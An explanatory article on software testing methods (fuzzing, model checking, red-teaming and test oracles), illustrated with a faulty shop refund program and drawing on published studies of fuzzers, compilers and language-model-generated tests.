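# Red-teaming, fuzzing and formal verification: how they find failures, and how far they reach into language and institutions

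## Systems, states, failures and the three methods

Fuzzing, formal verification and red-teaming are methods for finding how a system can fail. In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and looks for the ones that make it misbehave. In formal verification, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and tries to prove that the model has a stated property. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system as an adversary would. Software contains many defects for these methods to find. According to *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a textbook on one kind of formal verification, developers typically accept about one defect per thousand lines of code in a new release.

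The three methods developed separately. Computer scientists began proving programs correct in the 1960s, and by the 1970s they had a standard approach for programs that take an input, produce an output and stop, as Lamport (2025) recalls in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. Fuzzing began at the University of Wisconsin around 1990, after a researcher logged on from home during a storm and found that noise on the telephone line was crashing his programs. To reproduce this effect, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to almost 90 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, as they report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Red teams come from Cold War military planning, in which officers played the enemy against their own side's plans.

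### States and transitions

A state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it can do next. For a traffic light, Baier and Katoen take the state to be the current colour. For a running program, it is the value of every variable and the place the computer has reached in the program's text. The state space is the set of all states a system can be in under a given model, so the same object can have a small state space in one model and a large one in another. Colour is enough for a light on a fixed cycle, but if the light responds to waiting cars, the state has to include the cars too.

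*Computer Science and State Machines* (2016) defines a transition system using only a set S of states, a set I of initial states within S, and a next-state relation N, which is a set of pairs of states. If the pair (s, t) is in N, the system can go from s to t in one step. A computation is a chain of states that starts in I and follows only steps in N. A state is reachable if some computation leads to it.

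Baier and Katoen use a longer definition that also names the actions that cause the steps and labels the states with simple facts such as "paid" or "drink". Engineers can use these labels to write requirements. For Baier and Katoen's example, a vending machine that sells beer and soda, one requirement could be that the machine delivers a drink only after someone has put in a coin. When several steps lead out of a state, the definition doesn't specify which one the system takes or assign them probabilities. This is deliberate, because the next step may depend on a human user, whose choices the designer doesn't control.

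### The refund rule

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of an order. Customers may request partial refunds, but the refunds on one order may never total more than its price. An order's state consists of three numbers: the price p, the total r refunded so far, and the age d in days. Every order starts at (p, 0, 0), and two kinds of action can change its state.

| Action | Condition under the rule | Condition in the shop's program | Effect |
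|---|---|---|---|
| A day passes | none | none | d becomes d + 1 |
| Refund of x | d ≤ 30 and r + x ≤ p | d ≤ 30 and x ≤ p | r becomes r + x |

The two middle columns differ in one place. The programmer compared each request with the price and forgot the running total of refunds. On an order of 100, the program approves a refund of 60, moving the order from (100, 0, 0) to (100, 60, 0). It then approves another 60, moving the order to (100, 120, 0), so the shop has paid back 20 more than it received.

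Calling this wrong requires a specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is exact enough to check. Here, the specification requires that r ≤ p in every reachable state and that no refund be made once d is above 30. The two refunds of 60 are a counterexample, a specific input or sequence of actions that violates the specification. No shorter counterexample exists, because the first refund on any order starts from r = 0, where the program's condition and the rule's condition agree. A tester who tries only one refund per order will therefore see nothing wrong, however many orders they test.

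Baier and Katoen stress that correctness is always relative to a specification. If the shop's only written rule were that no refund may exceed the price, its program would be correct but would still lose money. Writing the rule exactly also requires decisions that the English leaves open, such as whether day 30 counts as "within 30 days" (in the table, it does). The first defects are often found at this stage. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, 55% of the informal requirements proved inconsistent.

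### Faults, failures and vulnerabilities

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that people call a "bug" in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

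In the shop, the fault is the comparison of x with p in the program's text. It can lie dormant for years while customers take each refund in a single payment. It becomes active when a later refund takes the total past the price. The error is then a recorded refund total of 120 against a price of 100, and the failure occurs when the excess money leaves the shop. If the card company refuses to send back more than the customer paid, the error does not lead to a failure. The fault remains, however, and will cost the shop money once it moves to a card company without that limit.

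A vulnerability is a fault that an adversary can use. The refund fault is one because customers choose the refund amounts. A customer who requests the full 100 every day from day 0 to day 30 collects 3,100 on an order of 100. A clerk who accidentally clicks twice on a refund of 60 triggers the same fault. An attack differs from an accident in the person's intent, which may not show in the program.

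What counts as a vulnerability depends on what the adversary can do. A threat model is a description of who the adversary is, what they want and what they can do. For the shop, it might describe a customer who wants money, can send refund requests of any size at any time, and cannot change the shop's records. Avižienis and colleagues also list corrupt insiders among the possible intruders. An employee who can edit the date of an order can get past the 30-day limit even if the refund program works perfectly. A security team that considered only the customer would have no reason to check who can edit order dates.

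### What each method would do with the refund program

A fuzzer would create many test orders and send random refund requests to each. Miller and colleagues describe their own testing similarly, as a random walk through the state space. On an order of 100, with whole amounts from 1 to 100, there are 10,000 possible pairs of requests, and 5,050 of them add up to more than 100, so random pairs would trigger the overpayment about half the time. The tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to recognise that a payment of 120 is wrong. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung. The refund program does neither, so it would pass their test no matter how long the fuzzer ran.

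For formal verification, an engineer could write the program's column of the table as a model and r ≤ p as the property, and give both to a model checker, a program that systematically explores a model's reachable states. It would return the two refunds of 60, or some other pair that overpays. If the engineer then corrects the condition and treats all ages above 30 as one, an order of 100 has 101 possible refunded sums and 32 possible ages. That makes 3,232 states, few enough for the checker to visit them all. Baier and Katoen wrote in 2008 that model checkers could list a hundred million to a billion states one by one. For systems too large to list, engineers look for a proof that covers many states at once.

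The result holds for the model, which may differ from the program. If an engineer built the model from the shop's written rule without reading the code, the model would contain the right comparison and the proof would succeed, but the shop would still pay 120. A subtler difference is timing. The table treats checking a request and paying it as a single step, but real programs often do them separately. Baier and Katoen give an example in which three processes share a number x that seems certain to stay between 0 and 200. When x is 200, one process checks that x is above 0, but before it subtracts 1, another process resets x to 0. The subtraction then makes x −1. The corrected program could fail in the same way if two refund requests arrived together. It could read r = 0 for both, approve both because 0 + 60 ≤ 100, and pay twice. A checker would not find this failure because the single-step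 model does not contain that sequence.

A red team would begin with the threat model and then try to get money out of the shop. Its members might split a refund into parts, or send two requests at the same instant from two phones. They might also call the help desk and talk an employee into changing the date of an order, which is not an action in the table. A red team can try actions that the model omits, which a model checker cannot do. But the team tries only what its members think of and have time for.

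Instead of programming the rule, the shop could write it into a policy for its staff, or into the instructions of a customer-service chatbot that runs on a language model. A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text so that, for any passage, it can compute how likely each possible next piece of text is. It produces a reply by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the passage. The shop's instruction, the customer's request and the chatbot's answer are therefore all text.

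### Finding a failure and showing there is none

Two refunds of 60 prove that the faulty program can overpay, and no number of correctly processed orders can disprove it. A passed test shows only that the program behaved correctly on that sequence of actions. The program may still fail on a sequence that nobody tried.

Testing every possible input can take too long even for one small component. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of the circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show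 the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

Read literally, the line is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, and that even with infinitely many inputs, tests show that there are no bugs on the inputs tested. The asymmetry therefore exists only while some states remain untested. The refund program can be tested exhaustively only for very short sequences of requests. For one order of 100, with amounts in cents, a machine that runs a million tests a second needs 100 seconds to test all pairs of requests, between eleven and twelve days for all sequences of three, and about 317 years for all sequences of four. These times assume that the price and the day stay fixed.

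A counterexample that a tester observes in the running program is conclusive if the specification is right. When one comes from a model, Baier and Katoen tell engineers to work out whether the design is wrong, the model does not match the design, or the property does not express what the shop wanted. Replaying the sequence on the real program is usually the quickest way to rule out a bad model. If the shop's program refuses the second 60, the model is inaccurate, and the engineer still does not know whether the program has a fault.

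Dijkstra's argument was about mechanisms that a tester treats as a black box, supplying inputs and looking only at the outputs. Such a tester can only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's answer was to look inside and use the structure of the program. Someone who reads the refund code can see that a single comparison decides every request, and can reason about that comparison for all amounts at once, which no number of sampled refunds would allow.

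## How fuzzing finds failures

The first fuzzers treated programs as black boxes. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So describe using a random character generator, a tool that typed its output into interactive programs, and scripts that automated the runs. None of these recorded what happened inside the program being tested. They ran the tests on six versions of UNIX, including one that had already gone through commercial product testing.

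Random characters work well for testing programs that accept any text, but they rarely get past an input format check. Hazimeh (2024), in *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)*, a doctoral thesis from EPFL, gives the example of a program that reads PNG images and rejects every file that does not begin with a fixed sequence of eight bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes this check about once in 2^64 (18 billion billion) tries, and all the other files test nothing beyond it.

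A tester who knows the format can write it as a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs, and let the fuzzer generate inputs from it. A grammar for the refund program might allow one order with a price, followed by any number of requests, each with a day and an amount. Mallissery and Wu point out in their survey, *Demystify the Fuzzing Methods*, that grammars take a lot of knowledge to write, especially for complex or proprietary formats. Inputs that obey every rule may also be too orderly to trigger a fault, in which case the fuzzer has to damage them afterwards.

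### The coverage-guided loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer can do without a grammar because it records which parts of the program each input runs. Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised, counted in units chosen beforehand. Here the unit is usually an edge, a jump from one block of instructions to another. The tester compiles the program with instrumentation, extra instructions that record each edge in a table called the coverage map. The map may also count how often each edge runs. If the map is small, two edges can share an entry, and the fuzzer may treat a new edge as one it has already recorded.

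The tester also supplies seeds, which are usually ordinary valid inputs such as a few small pictures. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes how AFL++ makes variants of these seeds. AFL++ and its predecessor AFL are the most widely used fuzzers. AFL++ picks a seed, favouring small ones and ones it has seldom picked before, and decides how many variants to make from it, from 16 to many thousands. To make each variant, it applies between 2 and 16 random changes in a row, drawn from 32 kinds. These include flipping one bit, adding a number up to 35 to a byte, deleting a block, and copying in a block from another seed.

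AFL++ then runs the program on the variant and reads the coverage map. If the program crashed, AFL++ saves the variant for a person to examine. If the variant reached code that no earlier input had reached, AFL++ adds it to the seeds so that later variants can build on it. AFL++ discards most of the others and repeats the process, typically millions of times. Hazimeh recalls a famous demonstration in which a fuzzer of this kind produced valid JPEG pictures without starting from one.

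Much of the research on fuzzing concerns the choices inside this loop, which engineers call scheduling. AFL++ picks each kind of change with a fixed probability, regardless of what came before it. Kitsios and colleagues measured how often each pair of changes led to new code in 13 programs, and found that some pairs worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Their fuzzer, MuoFuzz, chooses each change based on the one before. It reached the highest coverage in 10 of the 13 programs. In a separate collection of programs with known bugs, it found four bugs that AFL++ missed.

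### What feedback saves

Suppose a fault lies behind a branch that the program takes only if four bytes of the input equal a particular constant. Four bytes have 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that picks all four bytes at random needs that many tries on average, which takes about 50 days at a thousand runs a second.

Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time, and each correct byte leads to a new edge. The fuzzer needs an average of 256 tries to get the first byte right. It keeps that input and varies the second byte, which takes another 256 tries. All four bytes take 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about one second. Without feedback, the possibilities for each byte would multiply (256 × 256 × 256 × 256) instead of adding. The gain depends on keeping each partial success, because a fuzzer that returned to the original seed after every try would still have to guess all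 four bytes at once.

The figure of 1,024 tries holds only if every change hits the right byte. If the fuzzer also picks the position at random in a 100-byte file, each step takes 100 times as many tries. The total rises to 102,400, which still takes under two minutes.

The bigger problem is that programs often compare all four bytes in a single instruction. A guess with three correct bytes then runs the same code as a guess with none, so the coverage map doesn't show which guess is closer. Hazimeh describes two remedies. A tool called LAF rewrites the program during compilation to compare the bytes one by one. RedQueen, a fuzzer, monitors the two values in each comparison and copies the required one into the input. It can also repair checksums, numbers that a program computes from the rest of a file to detect damage. Compression is harder to deal with. PNG files store their pixels compressed,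 and random changes almost never leave a block that the program can decompress. Testers often switch off decompression, which may leave some of the program's functions untested.

### Solving for a branch

A tester can calculate the constant instead of guessing it. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program and records the condition that the input satisfied at each branch. It then negates one of these conditions and gives the result to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. Mallissery and Wu call fuzzing with this technique white-box fuzzing, and give Microsoft's Z3 as an example of a solver. For the 32-bit branch, the recorded condition is that the four bytes differ from the constant. The negated condition is that the bytes equal the constant, so the solver finds the answer at once, and the tool needs one more run instead of 4.3 billion.

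A refund request of 40 on day 5, for an order of 100, satisfies two conditions in the shop's program: d ≤ 30, where d is the day, and x ≤ p, where x is the refund and p is the order price. If the tool negates x ≤ p, the solver might return x = 101, which the program refuses as too large. If it negates d ≤ 30, the solver might return d = 31, which the program refuses as too late. These three runs cover everything the program can do with one request. To find the overpayment, the tester asks the solver for two refunds, x and y, that the program would accept individually but that together break the specification, so that x ≤ p, y ≤ p and x + y > p. One solution is 60 and 60.

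The difficulty is the number of paths, where a path is one complete series of choices at the branches. Even if every request arrives within 30 days, the program can approve or refuse each one based on its amount, so ten requests give 2^10 = 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion. A loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input adds a path for each possible number. Some tools therefore generate most inputs with an ordinary fuzzer and use the solver only for branches the fuzzer cannot get past.

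Many of these paths lead to the same state. For example, the shop might refund one order once for 60 and another order of the same price and age three times for 20 each. Both orders have the same refunded total, so the program will treat them identically from then on.

### The same code in different states

Code coverage has the opposite weakness, because it can treat different states as the same. In the refund program, an approved request, one that is too large and one that is too late together cover every edge without causing an overpayment. The overpayment needs two refunds on one order, so a fuzzer that creates a new order for every request would never find the fault.

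The fuzzer has to treat a sequence of requests on one order as a single input and keep the order's record between them. Random pairs of requests then overpay about half the time, as the earlier count of pairs showed. Coverage feedback helps little here, because two refunds of 60 run the same edges, the same number of times, as two refunds of 10. The programmer can report r to the fuzzer as additional feedback, so that an input reaching a new total counts as progress. Hazimeh describes a tool called IJON that accepts such annotations. Researchers used it on the video game Mario Bros., where the last location reached guided the fuzzer towards unexplored parts of a level.

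Network servers have states of this kind too. Hazimeh's example is a file server that accepts a user name (USER), then a password (PASS), and only then other commands, such as a request for the name of the current folder (PWD). If the fuzzer corrupts the user name while varying a later command, everything after it reaches only the server's error handling. Relying on coverage can also make the fuzzer discard a shorter route. If it first logs in by sending USER twice and then PASS, it later discards the sequence with a single USER because that sequence reaches no new code.

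Fuzzers for such systems save snapshots, which are copies of the running system that they can return to, and vary only the inputs that follow. Snapshots taken after one USER command and after two are in the same state, since the server is waiting for a password in both, but the fuzzer stores and explores them separately. Hazimeh's fuzzer, Tango, looks for these duplicates by taking inputs that produced new coverage from any snapshot and replaying them from the others. It then groups the snapshots from which the same inputs run the same code.

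Hazimeh tested this on eight programs, including servers and parsers (programs that read structured text), with five 24-hour runs for each. On average, there were about a fifth as many groups as snapshots. One exception was a DNS server, whose hundreds of snapshots fell into very few groups, as expected, because it handles each query independently. Hazimeh concludes that fuzzers relying only on code coverage could spend more than 80% of their time repeating work. If 100 snapshots form 20 groups and the fuzzer visits each snapshot once, 80 of the visits return to a group it has already explored.

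The 80% is therefore an inference from the number of snapshots, and nobody timed the duplicated work. It assumes that the fuzzer divides its time evenly, but most fuzzers favour some seeds over others. It also assumes that snapshots in one group are interchangeable, but Tango compares their behaviour only one input ahead and only by the code that runs. The faulty refund program never checks r, so it runs the same code for an order with r = 0 as for one with r = 60, whatever the request. Tango would put the two orders in the same group, even though the difference between them makes the overpayment possible.

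Hazimeh also added the grouping to two existing fuzzers and compared the states they reached with and without it. For expat, a parser, 64% of all the states found were reached only with grouping and 18% only without it. The fuzzers with grouping found more states in five of six programs and fewer in the DNS server, which had little state to discover. This is more direct evidence that grouping helps, although the comparison used Tango's own definition of a state. The fuzzers with grouping also found two previously unknown bugs.

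### From crashes to bugs

A long run can leave the tester with far more crashing inputs than bugs. In one of Hazimeh's experiments, 254,000 crashing inputs across ten programs came from only 39 bugs. Before developers can fix anything, they have to work out which crashes share a cause, which is called triage. The usual tools group crashes by the functions active at the moment of the crash, or by the code that ran before it. Hazimeh cites a study by Klees and colleagues in which such methods overstated the number of bugs by factors of 66 to 6,339. Hazimeh's alternative, Igor, first shortens the route each input takes to its crash, which removes code unrelated to the bug. It then groups the inputs by the shape of the remaining route. Igor sorted the 254,000 inputs into 48 groups.

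The largest public fuzzing effort is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google runs for open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that, five months after launch, the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. If it had run at that rate since launch, it would have processed about 1.5 trillion inputs for every bug found. By May 2025, according to the *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

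Google reported these totals itself, but individual findings are easy to check because each comes with an input that a developer can run. Google's *From finding to fixing* gives this as a reason to keep fuzzing now that AI agents also search source code for vulnerabilities. Google says the service's false alarm rate is near zero, while agents working alone often produce many false alarms.

### How reliable the research is

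An input that crashes a program usually crashes it again when someone else runs it. Claims that one fuzzer is better than another are harder to check, because fuzzers make random choices and their results can vary widely between runs. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed a random sample of 150 from the 289 fuzzing papers they identified at seven leading security and software-engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023. Of the 150, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as the spread between runs. In 55%, at least one experiment had fewer than ten runs.

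Some papers used a statistical test with too few runs for it to support their claim. The usual choice, the Mann-Whitney U test, compares only the ranks of the results. If two fuzzers are equally good and each is run three times, the six results can fall into 20 equally likely patterns. In two of these, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so chance alone produces such a result 10% of the time. Researchers normally accept a difference only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so even this result would not count as significant.

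Many papers also report how many new vulnerabilities their fuzzer found, counted in CVEs, the public identification numbers for security flaws. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and 26% had no public details.

The reviewers then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. The reasons varied:

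| Fuzzer | Claim or measurement in the original paper | What Schloegel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzJIT | 33% more coverage than a rival on one browser's JavaScript engine | 2% less coverage, perhaps because the paper used an outdated version of the rival |
| FishFuzz | A coverage measurement that included extra code only FishFuzz had tracked | On one program, a lead of 8.44% shrank to 1.69% with standard instrumentation |
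| DARWIN | An evolutionary method for choosing mutations improves coverage | No significant difference when random choices replaced the evolutionary method |
| MemLock | More "unique crashes" than AFL | Three actual bugs against AFL's four, on the three programs where they traced the causes |

Schloegel and colleagues chose these eight papers partly because something in the evaluations had caught their attention, so the failures do not show how often fuzzing papers in general are wrong. The review does give a reason to trust developer-confirmed bugs more than researchers' rankings of their fuzzers. That caution also applies to Tango, since Hazimeh's five runs per program are half the minimum they recommend.

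### Inputs written by language models

OSS-Fuzz can test a library's function only if a fuzz target leads to it. A fuzz target is a short piece of code, written by a programmer, that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some of the library's functions. In 2024 Google had a language model write additional targets. According to SC Media, they reached more than 370,000 lines of code that the existing targets had not, across 272 projects, and exposed 26 bugs that, in Google's view, the existing targets could not have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reported that one of these bugs had been in OpenSSL, a library most secure websites rely on, for two decades.

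In that project, the model wrote the connecting code and an ordinary fuzzer produced the inputs, but language models can also write the inputs. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, describe ChatAFL, a fuzzer in which a model extracts a network protocol's grammar from its published standard and writes new messages when coverage stops growing. This addresses a problem they find in ordinary fuzzers, which often stall when an input must obey rules that span several messages. They also warn that models produce invalid tests and inputs with too little variety.

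*FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) mainly addresses the lack of variety in the inputs a fuzzer generates. Its fuzzer tests compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, so the inputs are C or C++ programs. A language model writes them from instructions based on the programming language's documentation. The fuzzer compiles each program with an instrumented compiler, scores it mainly by the new compiler code it reaches, and gives the model a high-scoring program as the basis for the next batch. On its own, this loop tends to settle into one style of program, so FunFuzz runs several separate searches, each with its own starting topic, such as memory allocation or error handling. Every three hours, the more successful searches pass some of their best programs to the weaker ones.

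In repeated 24-hour runs on GCC, a widely used compiler, FunFuzz reached up to 27.1% more coverage in C and up to 31.0% more in C++ than Fuzz4All, an earlier fuzzer based on language models. On Clang, another compiler, the largest gains were 9.3% and 4.4%. These figures come from FunFuzz's own developers. The bug count is stronger evidence, because the compilers' developers confirmed 80 of the 119 distinct bugs FunFuzz found. All 119 were crashes or internal errors, the only failures FunFuzz detects, so it counts a run as a success even when the compiler translates a program wrongly, as long as the compiler finishes normally.

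## How a test recognises a failure

To catch wrong translations, FunFuzz would need a better oracle than crashes and internal errors. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and responses. The function may be partial, meaning it is undefined for some sequences.

Test inputs are easy to generate, but it is often hard to know the right output for each one. This is called the oracle problem. At a million tests a second, a fuzzer can run all 10,000 pairs of whole-number refunds on an order of 100 in a hundredth of a second. A clerk who spends ten seconds checking each result would need about 28 hours. For some programs, checking by hand would not help. Barr and colleagues quote an early description of programs that people write to find an answer and would not need if they already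 knew it.

Testers therefore look for oracles that work without the full answer. These differ mainly in how much someone has to specify about the program.

### Crashes and sanitizers

A tester can use a crash oracle without knowing what the program is for, because almost no program should crash. It is also the most common oracle in fuzzing. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the code of 1,068 fuzz targets from OSS-Fuzz and found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone. Only 18.9% checked whether the library worked as intended. OSS-Fuzz's bug totals are therefore weak evidence about how often these libraries return wrong answers without crashing.

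Many memory errors do not cause a crash. A program written in C can reserve ten bytes of memory and then write to an eleventh. The write changes whatever was stored there, and the program may keep running for a long time with the damaged value. A tool called a sanitizer adds checks to a program so that it stops as soon as such an error occurs.

The best-known sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, uses a memory allocator that leaves forbidden gaps around the blocks of memory it hands out and keeps freed blocks off limits for a while. The compiler also inserts instructions that check each read and write, and stop the program if it touches a forbidden address. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reported an average slowdown of 73% and more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. The LLVM compiler project's current documentation, also titled *AddressSanitizer*,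 gives a typical slowdown of 2x, so a fuzzer gets through about half as many inputs in the same time.

AddressSanitizer can miss a write that jumps over a gap and lands in another block in use. It also doesn't check for reads of memory the program never filled in, but a separate sanitizer does. None of these tools would detect the refund fault, because a refund total of 120 is an ordinary number in properly reserved memory.

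### Comparing implementations

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same thing and compares the outputs. Suppose a second programmer writes a refund program from the shop's policy and gets it right. After two requests for 60 on an order of 100, the first program has paid 120 and the second 60. The tester can see that something is wrong without working out the correct total, but still has to find out which program is at fault. With three or more programs, the tester can provisionally trust the majority.

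Compilers suit this method because many exist for the same language and their developers have rarely written down exact requirements for each optimisation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared the outputs. Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so the comparison needs only one number from each executable.

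Most of the work on Csmith went into ensuring that when compilers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. If a program does any of these, compilers can give different results without any of them being wrong. The standard also lists 52 kinds of behaviour for which a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith avoids both by analysing each piece of code as it writes it. It discards unsafe pieces and adds checks around arithmetic that might overflow.

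Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC. GCC's developers classed 25 of their 79 as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison so that 1 came out as greater than 255.

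Code coverage would not have predicted this success. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to the test suites of GCC and of Clang, LLVM's C compiler, line coverage rose by only 0.45 percentage points for GCC and 0.15 for Clang. The existing suites already ran nearly all the code that the random programs reached, but not with the combinations of language features that made it fail.

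One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had mathematically proved that much of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the source program, and the proof did not cover that part. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large. A later tool, the assembler, rejected them.

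Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which performs optimisations and had been proved correct. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs they found were in the middle end. They also spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in CompCert's development version and found none. These results are good evidence that the proofs prevented a kind of bug that every other compiler tested had. They are also evidence that the proofs gave no protection against mistakes in unproved code or in the description of the processor.

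Differential testing misses a mistake that all the implementations share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared many errors. Two programmers who read the same vague refund policy could easily both forget the running total, and both their programs would then give 120.

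The second implementation can also be the same program running in a different mode. Payer's *From "What The Fuzz?" To "All The Fuzz!"* describes DUMPLING, a fuzzer for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 starts by running code slowly and later switches to an optimised version. DUMPLING compares the contents of memory in the two modes, and has found eight new bugs.

### Checking a relation between outputs

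Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester runs it on several related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e^x. A tester who does not know e^0.3 or e^−0.3 still knows that their product must be 1, apart from rounding. The relation need not involve arithmetic. For example, a search for pages containing either of two words should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them.

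For the refund program, a natural relation is that splitting a refund must not raise the total paid. This needs careful wording, because a test that applied it literally would report a failure in a correct program. If a customer asks for 120 in one request on an order of 100, the correct program refuses and pays nothing. If the customer asks for 60 twice, it pays the first 60 and refuses the second, so the split raises the total from 0 to 60.

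The tester can expose the fault by checking that no series of refunds pays more than one refund of the full price on an identical order. The correct program never pays more than 100 for a series, but the faulty one pays 120 for two requests of 60 each. Restricting the relation to totals that the program would approve in one request would miss the fault, because the faulty program also handles refunds correctly when they add up to 100 or less.

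This relation is most useful when the correct refund is hard to calculate, for example because of discounts and delivery charges. The tester can check that customers don't get more by asking twice without knowing the correct amount. Researchers who test tax software likewise compare taxpayers whose cases should have the same result.

### Assertions

An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a given condition is false. The shop's programmer could assert after every refund that the total refunded is no more than the price. Any overpayment during fuzzing would then crash the program, which the fuzzer can detect.

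An assertion can only check a condition that someone has thought of. A programmer who forgot the running total when writing the refund check may forget it again when writing the assertion, and assert only that each refund is at most the price. A different person is more likely to notice the omission.

Tools can also suggest conditions. Barr and colleagues describe Daikon, which starts with a large set of possible conditions, runs the program on a set of tests, and drops every condition that some run violates. If the shop's tests make only one refund per order, Daikon keeps r ≤ p, which could later catch the overpayment. If they include two refunds of 60, Daikon drops r ≤ p and treats the fault as normal behaviour. Daikon may also keep a condition that is true only by accident, such as r ≤ 80 when no test refunded more. People have to weed these out, and in one study that Barr and colleagues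 cite, they misclassified half of the incorrect conditions Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

### False alarms and missed failures

An oracle can reject correct behaviour, which is a false positive, or accept a failure, which is a false negative. Barr and colleagues define both errors against a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if it has no false negatives and complete if it has no false positives, but in general no usable oracle is both.

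| Oracle for the refund program | A failure it could accept | A correct behaviour it could reject |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Two refunds of 60 on an order of 100 | A deliberate stop when the order database is unavailable |
| Second implementation | An overpayment that both programs make | A refund on day 30, if the second programmer took "within 30 days" to exclude it |
| Splitting relation | A payment of 110 when a customer requests a single full refund on an order of 100 | Refunds of 60 and 40 on day 30, if the tester requests the single refund on day 31 |
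| Assertion that r ≤ p | A refund on day 40 | Compensation for a late delivery, if the program adds it to r |

In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues present a tool that generates test cases to expose an oracle's false positives and uses mutation testing to expose its false negatives. In mutation testing, the tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether the oracle detects them. If the tool changed the corrected refund program to compare each request only with the price again, the assertion r ≤ p would detect the change, but an assertion that each refund is at most the price would not. The tester would then know that the second assertion is too weak.

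Two oracles may also give different verdicts on the same behaviour. Developers often use the previous version of a program as an oracle for the next one, assuming that the old behaviour was right. If the shop's old tests recorded a payment of 120 for two requests of 60, the corrected program would fail those tests but satisfy the assertion. The disagreement over day 30 in the table comes from the wording of the policy rather than a coding mistake by either programmer, and the shop has to settle it.

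A person usually has to resolve such conflicts and judge any output that has no automatic oracle. Random inputs slow this down, because people find meaningless data hard to interpret. Barr and colleagues report that Afshan and others used a statistical model of language to generate more readable test strings, which people judged faster and more accurately. When the output is text, testers often use a language model to judge it.

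### Relations written by language models

Because so few fuzz targets check for correct results, Qian and colleagues tried using language models to add these checks. They tested three models released in 2024 and 2025 (GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1) on one existing fuzz target from each of ten widely used libraries. The models proposed 3,475 metamorphic relations. After removing duplicates, two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and judged 77.3% of the original 3,475 applicable.

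The models then wrote 12,351 new fuzz targets containing these relations as assertions, and 6,228 (50.4%) passed the researchers' checks. Most of the rejected targets compiled but crashed in more than one run in 10,000, which the researchers took as a sign of a false alarm. This filter is sensible for libraries that others have already fuzzed for years, where an easily triggered bug is unlikely to have survived. It would be a bad filter for the refund program, where the splitting relation fails on about half of all random pairs, because it would discard a test that detects a real bug.

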